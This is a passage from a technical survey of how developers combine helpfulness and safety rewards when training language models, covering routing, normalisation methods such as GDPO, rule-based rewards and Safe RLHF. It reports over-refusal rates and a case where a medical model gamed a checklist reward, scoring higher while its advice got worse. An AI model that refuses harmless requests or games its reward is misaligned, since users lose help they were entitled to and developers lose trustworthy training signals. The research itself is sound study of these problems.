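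Developers can reduce these errors by paying special attention to prompts that sound dangerous. Kim and colleagues added harmless requests with alarming wording to their training data and used the helpfulness reward for them, which reduced refusals without making the model less safe. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a separate category for sensitive prompts. A safe response earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt but only 0.5 on a sensitive one, where answering the question earns 1.0, so refusing a sensitive prompt misses most of the available reward.

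The proportion of harmful prompts may matter even when every prompt is tagged correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During reinforcement learning, the model got better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones, and a later training stage reversed both changes. The ratio is a plausible cause, but the same judge graded both kinds of task, and other parts of the training could have had the same effect.

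### Judging the request instead of the answer

Even with perfect tags, routing depends on the request, while the harm comes from the answer. A question about opening a locked car might come from a thief or from somebody who has lost their keys. The assistant could explain how to get past the lock, or it could suggest calling a locksmith. If the prompt is tagged, suggesting a locksmith earns no credit for being useful. A request for a thriller about a chemist looks harmless, but the story could contain a working recipe for a poison.

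Llama 2's gate partly answers this objection. Unlike R1's rule, it checks answers to untagged prompts for harm, so it might catch the recipe. But neither rule checks answers to tagged prompts for usefulness, so neither can reward the locksmith suggestion for being helpful.

Routing makes sense for requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A helpfulness score mostly rewards the wrong behaviour when somebody asks for bomb instructions, and differences in the safety score are mostly noise when somebody asks how to bake bread. Requests in between are difficult because a good answer has to be both useful and careful.

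*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still routes prompts, rewarding safe reasoning and safe answers on harmful prompts and using a different reward model to discourage refusals on harmless ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead scores each answer to a safety-related prompt for both helpfulness and safety. This gives credit to a safe partial answer but requires a rule for combining the two scores.

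## Putting the two scores on a common scale

Combining the two scores means treating some amount of helpfulness as worth some amount of safety. Raw scores are a poor basis for this because how much a one-point difference means depends on how the developer trained each reward model.

Suppose a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and a safety model's have a standard deviation of 1. A detailed answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while a more cautious answer scores 3 and 1. The raw scores add up to 5 for the detailed answer and 4 for the cautious one. If the developer first divides each score by its model's standard deviation, the totals become 0.5 for the detailed answer and 1.75 for the cautious one. Adding raw scores with equal weights therefore gives more influence to the model with the wider spread.

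A gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how predictable a preference is, not how much it matters. For example, the helpfulness gap can be large because annotators almost all agree that one answer is slightly clearer, while the safety gap is small because they split over whether medical advice is dangerous.

A pairwise training loss also leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary. This can cause trouble under routing, because a single batch contains safety scores for some prompts and helpfulness scores for others.

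### Llama 2's logit and whitening steps

Meta rescaled Llama 2's scores after choosing between them:

1. Select the safety score or the helpfulness score for each response, using the piecewise rule.
2. Apply the logit to the selected score.
3. Whiten the results by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

The logit restores differences between scores that the sigmoid compresses near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 become 2.94 and 4.60, a gap of about 1.65, while 0.50 and 0.54 become 0 and 0.16. Whitening then gives the rewards a standard deviation of 1, however widely the reward models' scores vary. Meta found whitening important for stability and for keeping the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty.

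But whitening at this point treats the selected scores as if they came from one model. Suppose a batch has two responses to a tagged prompt, with safety logits of 3 and 1, and two responses to an ordinary prompt, with helpfulness logits of 0 and −2. The four scores together have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.80.

| Response | Logit | After whitening | After also subtracting the prompt's average |
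|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged prompt, better response | 3 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Tagged prompt, worse response | 1 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Ordinary prompt, better response | 0 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary prompt, worse response | −2 | −1.39 | −0.55 |

Whitening has given the worse response to the tagged prompt a positive reward and the better response to the ordinary prompt a negative one. An algorithm that used these rewards directly would reinforce the first response and discourage the second. Whitening each model's scores separately would avoid this, giving the better response 1 and the worse response −1 for both prompts.

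### How far PPO corrects the offset

PPO's updates depend on the advantage, which is the reward minus the value model's prediction. If the value model has learned to predict the average reward for each prompt, 0.83 for the tagged one and −0.83 for the ordinary one, subtracting its predictions removes the offset and gives the advantages in the last column of the table.

However, the correction depends on how well the value model predicts these averages. It has to learn them during training, and its input includes the text of a prompt but not its tag. The gate makes prediction harder still, because on an untagged prompt, one careless sentence in the response can switch the reward from the helpfulness score to the safety score, and the value model can't predict this from the prompt.

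Even a perfect value model can't restore the size of the differences between responses. Suppose the helpfulness model had scored both of its responses 4 points lower, which its pairwise loss allows. The scores in the batch would then be 3, 1, −4 and −6, with a standard deviation of about 3.64. After whitening, the gap between the two responses to each prompt would be 0.55 instead of 1.11. An arbitrary constant would have halved the useful part of the reward and made the KL penalty twice as strong relative to it.

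GRPO avoids the offset because it subtracts the actual average for each prompt instead of a predicted one. But when a developer adds two scores, GRPO does not correct for the difference in their spreads.

### GDPO normalises before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published by the chip company NVIDIA in January, change the order of the steps. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total within the group of responses to a prompt. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first:

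$$A_h = \frac{r_h - \text{mean}(r_h)}{\text{std}(r_h)}, \qquad A_s = \frac{r_s - \text{mean}(r_s)}{\text{std}(r_s)}, \qquad A = w_h A_h + w_s A_s$$

$r_h$ and $r_s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores, $w_h$ and $w_s$ are their weights, and the means and standard deviations are computed within one group. If every response in a group has the same helpfulness score, that score contributes nothing, and the same is true of safety. GDPO then whitens the totals over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow as a developer adds more rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

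The simplest example has two responses per group, rewards of 0 or 1, and equal weights. In the table, (1,0) means a response that earned the helpfulness reward but not the safety reward.

| Rewards of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

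GRPO divides the total rewards by their spread, so its update is equally strong whether the better response earned one reward or both. GDPO's update is twice as strong when the response earned both.

Exact ties like these are common with pass-or-fail rewards but rare with reward models, whose scores are continuous. For helpfulness and safety, GDPO's more important effect is to equalise the spreads of the two scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposed separate normalisation a few months before GDPO, proves that if $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, this method gives each a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the final advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. Without separate normalisation, standard deviations of 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would give correlations of 0.97 and 0.24, so the training signal would mostly reflect helpfulness. With separate normalisation, shifting or stretching either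 reward model's scores has no effect on the result.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

NVIDIA's experiments used rewards that a program can check. For tool calling, one reward was for making the right call and the other for correct formatting. For mathematics, one was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME in the table is a mathematics competition.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
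|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
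| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row. On AIME, though, both methods made the models less accurate than before training, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten.

In coding with two rewards, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher on four tests. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's code had fewer bugs.

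*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' log of reinforcement learning runs, reports less favorable results for GDPO. None of the four variants it lists beat a baseline that used a single gated reward. The plain version had five rewards, and the log attributes its failure to the minor ones diluting the signal for correctness. Another variant failed partly because it ran out of memory, so the log is weak evidence against the method itself.

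### Results on helpfulness and safety

NVIDIA didn't test GDPO on helpfulness and safety, but three later papers did, as a baseline for their own methods: *GD²PO* by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *ORPG* by Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* by Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026). All three trained small assistants on Alpaca, a collection of mostly ordinary instructions, and tested them on Alpaca and two safety datasets. The figures below are averages over the three test sets and can't be compared between rows.

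| Experiment | Helpfulness, GRPO | Helpfulness, GDPO | Safety, GRPO | Safety, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 | 5.22 | 6.34 | 6.30 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.87 | 5.06 | 5.98 | 6.14 |
| Fang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 5.11 | 5.17 | 6.41 | 6.44 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | 3.62 | 3.59 | 4.62 | 4.60 |

Only the Qwen2.5 7B model improved much. The Llama model became slightly more helpful and slightly less safe, as one would expect if normalisation had only changed the balance between the two scores. The scores come from the same kind of reward models that the researchers used for training, so they show how well each method raised reward-model scores. None of these experiments directly measured refusals or harmful answers.

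### Normalisation can amplify noise

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify noise, especially in the safety score. When somebody asks how to bake bread, every answer is safe, and the small differences in the safety score are noise. GDPO enlarges these differences until the safety scores vary as much as the helpfulness scores.

Suppose one answer about bread scores 3 for helpfulness and 4.00 for safety, and another scores 0 and 4.01. If these are the only two responses in the group, GDPO gives the first answer 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, so a difference of 0.01 in safety cancels a difference of 3 in helpfulness. In larger groups the two scores rarely cancel exactly, but noise in the safety score still gets as much weight as the helpfulness score.

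*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same problem when there is only one reward model. Normalisation gives every prompt equal influence, even if the differences between its responses are mostly noise. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation improved the quality and variety of the trained model's answers.

But leaving out the division isn't enough when two rewards are on different scales. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on tool calling, where the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The resulting model formatted 0% of its outputs correctly.

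A compromise is to measure each reward model's spread once, on a fixed set of responses, and divide its scores by that number throughout training. Fang and colleagues calibrate their scores this way on held-out data, then subtract the average within each group. A safety difference of 0.01 then stays tiny, and a reward model with a wide spread no longer dominates the combined score. The fixed numbers may become outdated as the assistant changes, so a developer would need to check them periodically.

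### What scaling cannot settle

A common scale doesn't determine whether helpfulness or safety matters more. With equal weights, GDPO gives responses with (helpfulness, safety) rewards of (1,0) and (0,1) the same advantage, so bomb instructions can tie with a refusal. GDPO also doesn't separate three responses with rewards (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), although Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest it would. Each response's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite, so all three advantages are zero.

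GDPO can even favour the dangerous response. Suppose the assistant writes four responses to the bomb request:

| Response | Helpfulness and safety rewards | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | (1,0) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Useless instructions | (0,0) | −1.50 | −1.37 |
| Refusal | (0,1) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Another refusal | (0,1) | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Only one response is helpful, while two are safe. Normalisation gives more credit for the rarer quality, so the response with working instructions gets the highest advantage. Doubling the weight on safety would reverse the order in this group, but rescaling cannot determine whether to do so, because that is a value judgement.

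Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object that under GDPO a response with a safety violation can still have a positive total advantage if it does well enough on the other rewards. They trained an assistant to talk with simulated dementia patients, where a violation might be permitting something dangerous. The violation rate was 11.5% with GRPO and 7.6% with GDPO. Adding a veto, which replaces the total advantage of any violating conversation with a fixed negative number, cut GDPO's rate to 2.8%. The quality of care fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72.

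GDPO reduced violations in that experiment despite the flaw, but the veto reduced them much further. If the fixed penalty is too small, a clumsy but harmless conversation can still end up with a lower advantage than a dangerous one.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object more generally to averaging normalised rewards, since a high score on one can hide a failure on another. Their method replaces the average with a soft minimum:

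$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{e^{-kA_h} + e^{-kA_s}}{2}\right)$$

When $k$ is close to zero, the soft minimum is close to the ordinary average, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lower of the two values. Normalised scores of 2 and −1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but with $k$ at 1 the soft minimum is −0.36 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with this method and 0.207 with GDPO, averaged over five runs. HealthBench uses many grading criteria and does not test helpfulness against safety. The soft minimum would reward a safe partial answer that does reasonably well on both scores. But it treats the two scores equally, so bomb instructions with normalised scores of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety would still tie with a refusal that scores −1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

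Liu, Liu and colleagues instead discard responses whose two advantages have opposite signs, because adding them cancels part of the signal. Compared with GDPO, this raised the overall score from 5.76 to 5.81 on the Llama model and from 5.60 to 5.70 on the Qwen model. But it could be a bad choice for dangerous requests. The filter would remove bomb instructions with a high helpfulness score and a low safety score, so training would no longer discourage them.

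NVIDIA's paper prioritises one reward over another by counting the second only if the first reaches a threshold. In the mathematics experiments, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Counting the length reward only for correct answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of its answers were then too long. The equivalent for an assistant would be to count helpfulness only for sufficiently safe responses. The threshold would have to apply to the safety score before normalisation, because a normalised score measures only how a response compares with the rest of its group.

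### Optimising each reward separately

Liang and colleagues argue that merging the rewards before the update always makes them compete. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate version of the assistant for each reward and combines the versions when the assistant writes a response. For helpfulness and safety, PRISM adds a third, negative version that learns from responses that score badly on either reward.

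The versions share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix in the input. For each new token, the network runs once with every prefix and produces three sets of logits, the numbers that determine how likely each possible token is. PRISM combines them as

$$z = \alpha_h z_h + \alpha_s z_s - \gamma z_-$$

where $z_h$, $z_s$ and $z_-$ come from the helpful, safe and negative versions, and the weights satisfy $\alpha_h + \alpha_s - \gamma = 1$. Each version learns from its own normalised rewards, so differences in scale between the reward models don't matter.

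The weights given to the helpful and safe versions affect the combined probability. Suppose the next token will begin either bomb instructions or a refusal. The helpful version gives the instructions a 90% probability, and the safe version gives them 1%. With equal weights and no negative version, the combined probability is about 23%. Raising the safe version's weight to 0.7 lowers it to about 7%.

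Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 3B:

| Test set | Helpfulness: GRPO | GDPO | PRISM | Safety: GRPO | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 6.33 | 6.36 |

PRISM scored highest in every case, but by small margins. Its smallest safety gain was on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around safety. Running three versions needs about three times the computation, but it took only 1.5% longer per response in the researchers' tests because the network processes them in parallel.

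A developer can change PRISM's weights after training, which could be useful for serving different customers, but anyone who controls the weights can also turn safety down. The researchers showed that changing the weights works as expected for tool calling, but they didn't test it on helpfulness and safety.

Fang and colleagues keep a single assistant but calculate a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase that reward fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their method reduces how much the larger one dominates. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that directly opposes the other, then adds what remains.

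This method averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for safety over the same three test sets, compared with GDPO's 5.17 and 6.44. These are the largest gains of the three papers, and they were consistent over three training runs. The method can also give one reward priority by leaving its gradient intact and adjusting only the other. Fang and colleagues gave priority to correctness in mathematics, but treated helpfulness and safety equally.

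## Adding the scores with fixed or fitted weights

The simplest rule that uses both scores for every response is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_h\,r_h(x,y) + w_s\,r_s(x,y)$$

Here $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores, and $w_h$ and $w_s$ are their weights. The table calculates the sum from the earlier invented scores for the bomb request and the frozen process. In the frozen process example, the safety model wrongly gives the explanation a low score.

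| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, equal weights | Sum, safety counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb | Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Make a bomb | Vague instructions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Make a bomb | Explanation of the danger, with a safe alternative | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 2.36 |
| Make a bomb | Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 2.02 |
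| Kill a frozen process | Explanation | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Kill a frozen process | Refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The safe partial answer ranks first under both sets of weights because the sum counts its helpfulness, which routing doesn't. But with equal weights, vague bomb instructions rank above a bare refusal, because their 0.70 advantage in helpfulness outweighs their 0.66 disadvantage in safety. Doubling the weight on safety corrects this, but then the refusal wrongly ranks above the explanation on the other prompt.

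This trading of one objective for another is called compensation, and a large safety weight can only limit it. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and safety counts ten times as much, even perfect helpfulness can't make up for a safety difference of more than 0.1. However, an error of 0.1 in the safety score then changes the total as much as going from the lowest helpfulness score to the highest. If the helpfulness score has no upper limit, as with raw Bradley–Terry scores, no finite weight rules out compensation.

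### What compensation does in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical advice by training Qwen3 4B with a reward that added up points from a checklist for each question. The model's score on HealthBench's checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether a response gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

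Each item on such a checklist earns its points regardless of how hard it is to satisfy. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether somebody needs an ambulance, and a language model can produce the reminder very easily. The researchers confirmed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

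Scoring the same items in groups, with points only when every item in a group holds, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also voids a group if the answer meets a set condition such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. That is still far below the untrained model, so compensation probably isn't the whole explanation. The damage also depended on the subject. Judges who compared answers without a checklist preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in creative writing. A long checklist offers many more easy points than two scores do, though a helpfulness model that rewards length or detail could have a similar effect.

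Some recent methods still add the scores but prevent high scores on some criteria from making up for a serious failure on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cuts the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training software agents, groups its criteria and gives a whole group a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict criterion. OpenAI's later reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* is zero for a truly unsafe response, however helpful it is.

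A gentler change is to bend the safety score before adding it. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread matters more to somebody who has none. With their chosen settings, the reward is $r_h + f(r_s)$, where

$$f(r_s) = \begin{cases} \ln(r_s + 1) & \text{if } r_s > 0 \\ 2r_s & \text{if } r_s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

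Under the plain sum, a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for safety ties with one that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, since both total 1. After the change, the first gets −2 and the second gets 0.69.

In a test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this version beat the plain sum in 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties and 75% of the harmlessness ones, though more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Oddly, removing the doubled penalty but keeping the logarithm made the assistant so evasive that its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%, even though this change only weakens the incentive to be safe. Results that vary this much are weak evidence for any particular formula.

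### Sparrow

Google DeepMind (2022) used an early sum of this kind to train Sparrow, a dialogue assistant. The developers wrote rules for good dialogue, then asked people about each rule separately and which responses they preferred. They trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate, from a rule and the conversation, whether the response broke that rule. They then used the sum of the preference and rule scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

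After training, Sparrow broke a rule 8% of the time when people tried to trick it into doing so, about a third of the rate for the original dialogue model. It gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions. Neither figure is a refusal rate, so neither measures how much the rule score reduced helpfulness.

Mu and colleagues note that Sparrow relied on more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. It also had no step to ensure that the combined reward ranked responses correctly. Their method adds such a step and replaces most of the human labels with a language model's judgements.

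### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had used an earlier form of rule-based rewards for GPT-4, whose early version refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how a GPT-4 classifier graded responses against a written rubric and supplied an extra reward during PPO. This reward favoured refusing harmful prompts and answering safe ones. OpenAI computed weights for it to overcome unwanted preferences in the ordinary reward model. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used such rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini.

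Mu and colleagues' version starts with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, which doesn't separate a perfect refusal from forbidden content. A moderation model sorts about 6,700 safety-related prompts by topic, which determines which of three types of response each should get. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for requests about self-harm, declines but acknowledges the user's distress and encourages them to seek help. The third type is to comply.

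A second language model, the grader, then judges a set of yes/no statements about each response, called propositions. Their role depends on the response type:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No set role |
| Says the assistant can't comply | Required | Desired | No set role |
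| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No set role |
| Answers completely and accurately | Unacceptable | No set role | Desired |

The grader's probability of answering "yes" to each proposition becomes a number called a feature. Five more features give the probability that the response falls into each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The researchers calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, so a response can't score highly as "ideal" by doing well on most of the requirements and failing one. This limits compensation among the rules. Compensation between the rules and the helpfulness score remains possible, because the total reward is still a sum:

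$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_h(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

### Fitting the weights

To choose the weights, the researchers had a language model write four responses to each prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The written rules determine their order, so nobody has to rank them by hand. The weights then minimise a hinge loss over the set $D$ of pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$:

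$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero for a pair once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions a 4 and a polite refusal a 1. If the rules add −1 to the instructions and 1 to the refusal, the totals are 3 and 2 and the loss is 2. If better weights change these additions to −1.5 and 2.5, the totals become 2.5 and 3.5 and the loss falls to zero. Making the rules count for more would then not reduce the loss any further, and it would increase the penalty on large weights. According to OpenAI, this means the helpfulness model still strongly influences matters such as writing style.

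Fitting also solves much of the scaling problem. The loss includes the helpfulness score, so the rule weights adapt to that score's spread, and any constant specific to a prompt cancels out of the difference. A grader may also separate good responses from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally to the reward. Fitted weights can partly correct for this because they depend on the grader's outputs.

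Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. Before starting PPO, a developer can check how often the total reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one on held-out prompts. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for harmless requests.

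### Results

Mu and colleagues compared three assistants of roughly GPT-4's size. One used only helpfulness data, one added human safety labels after the researchers corrected the imbalance in refusals, and one added rule-based rewards to the helpfulness score. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which assistant wrote them. Automatic graders also scored responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and to the harmless prompts in XSTest.

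| Training | Human judges: not unsafe | Human judges: not over-refusing | WildChat: not unsafe | XSTest: not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe responses and added very few refusals. Human safety data removed more unsafe responses but also added many more refusals.

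The human evaluation probably makes the helpfulness-only assistant look safer than it is. It used 283 harmless prompts and 70 that called for a refusal, and the "not unsafe" figure seems to cover responses to both. If so, the assistant's 6.4% failure rate is about 22 responses. If nearly all of those were replies to the 70 prompts that called for a refusal, the assistant failed on almost a third of them, which matches the WildChat result. By the same calculation, the assistant with rule-based rewards failed on about 14%, well above its 4% on WildChat.

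The WildChat figures in the table come from the same kind of grader that supplied the training reward, so they may favour the rules. But the improvement was also large when measured with Meta's Llama Guard 2, which rated 85.7% of responses as not unsafe with helpfulness data alone and 95.2% with the rules.

These comparisons change both the source of the safety labels and the method of combining scores. They are therefore good evidence that this way of training works, but weaker evidence that adding scores is better than other ways of combining them.

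### What shifts the balance

The researchers ran most of their ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, on a smaller assistant. Judging by the paper's discussion of these results, their safety and over-refusal headings are swapped, so the table below corrects them. The last column shows how often the assistant responded in the ideal style to requests it should refuse.

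| Reward | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| The same, without the helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
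| Helpfulness plus rules, hand-set weights ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Adding rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusal by 16 points but also lowered safety by about 3 points. A rule term can therefore correct a reward model that favors refusal too strongly, as well as one that favors compliance too strongly.

Dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts turns the method into a form of routing. Over-refusal then rose by 2.4 points, a small difference given standard errors of more than a point on each figure, and safety hardly changed. But the rules already reward a complete answer to a harmless request, so the helpfulness score contributed less than it would alongside a reward model trained only for safety.

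The hand-set weights ran from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and a second version made them ten times larger. Models trained with either version were safer than those trained with the fitted weights but refused more harmless requests. The larger weights improved safety by only 2.4 points over the smaller ones but raised the share of refusals with the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%. The smaller weights were probably large enough to make most refusals score higher than disallowed content, but too small to override how the helpfulness model ranked different refusals.

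A better grader mainly reduced over-refusal. Across four grader sizes, average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% to 94%, while the assistant's safety stayed roughly constant. The smallest grader produced a reward that misranked 33% of comparisons for harmless requests but only 5% for hard refusals, so it was much less reliable about when to help than about when to refuse.

Even with the reward unchanged, raising the proportion of training prompts that call for a hard refusal made the assistant safer and more likely to over-refuse. A developer who tunes only the weights may therefore be correcting for an imbalance in the prompts.

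### When fitting works

Fitting the weights works best when a developer can write down which response should rank higher and a grader can recognise the difference, such as whether a refusal contains an apology. Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where rules are harder to state. They suggest using rules for the parts that are easy to check, such as a ban on slang, and leaving overall quality to a reward model trained on human preferences.

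The target ranking also depends on labelling each prompt with the right response type. People agreed with 90% of the automatic labels for hard refusals and 85% of those for compliance. A wrong label makes the fitted reward favour the wrong kind of response, as a wrong tag does under routing.

A good fit also doesn't guarantee the right order for responses that the assistant discovers later. The loss is designed to produce a lead of 1 point on the responses in the fitting data. If PPO finds an unsafe response with a helpfulness score several points higher than any of those, that response can still rank above a safe one. Refitting the weights on the assistant's own recent responses would help, and it takes little compute.

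In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) extended fitted weights to a much broader set of behaviours. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and kept the 89 that varied enough to be useful in their experiments. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it, so harsh feedback and overly soft feedback became separate criteria. Some behaviours can't be judged from one response. To detect sycophancy, for example, the grader compared the response with new ones written after removing the user's opinion from the prompt.

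The researchers had the model they were about to train rank the responses, then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to those rankings instead of to an order derived from rules. This avoids having to write a rule for every conflict, but the reward reflects that model's preferences. They found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, and corrected this by changing one of the weights.

They then raised the weight on fulfilling requests and fine-tuned three models, of 12 to 20 billion parameters, on the highest-scoring responses. All three became more helpful and more harmful.

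## Adjusting the safety weight during training

Developers must set the weights in a weighted sum before training starts, but the right weight on safety is hard to know in advance. It also changes during training, because an assistant that has stopped writing dangerous answers needs less pressure than one that still writes them. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues have the developer set a limit on harm instead, and training adjusts the weight to meet that limit. They measure harm with a score called the cost, and a cost above zero marks a response as unsafe.

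### From a limit to a weight

Dai and colleagues started from the demand that no response should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for everything an assistant might write, so they limited the average cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_h(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Here $r_h$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost and $\tau$ is the limit. The averages run over the training prompts and the responses that the trained model $\pi$ writes to them.

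The standard way to handle such a limit is to move it into the objective, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r_h(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

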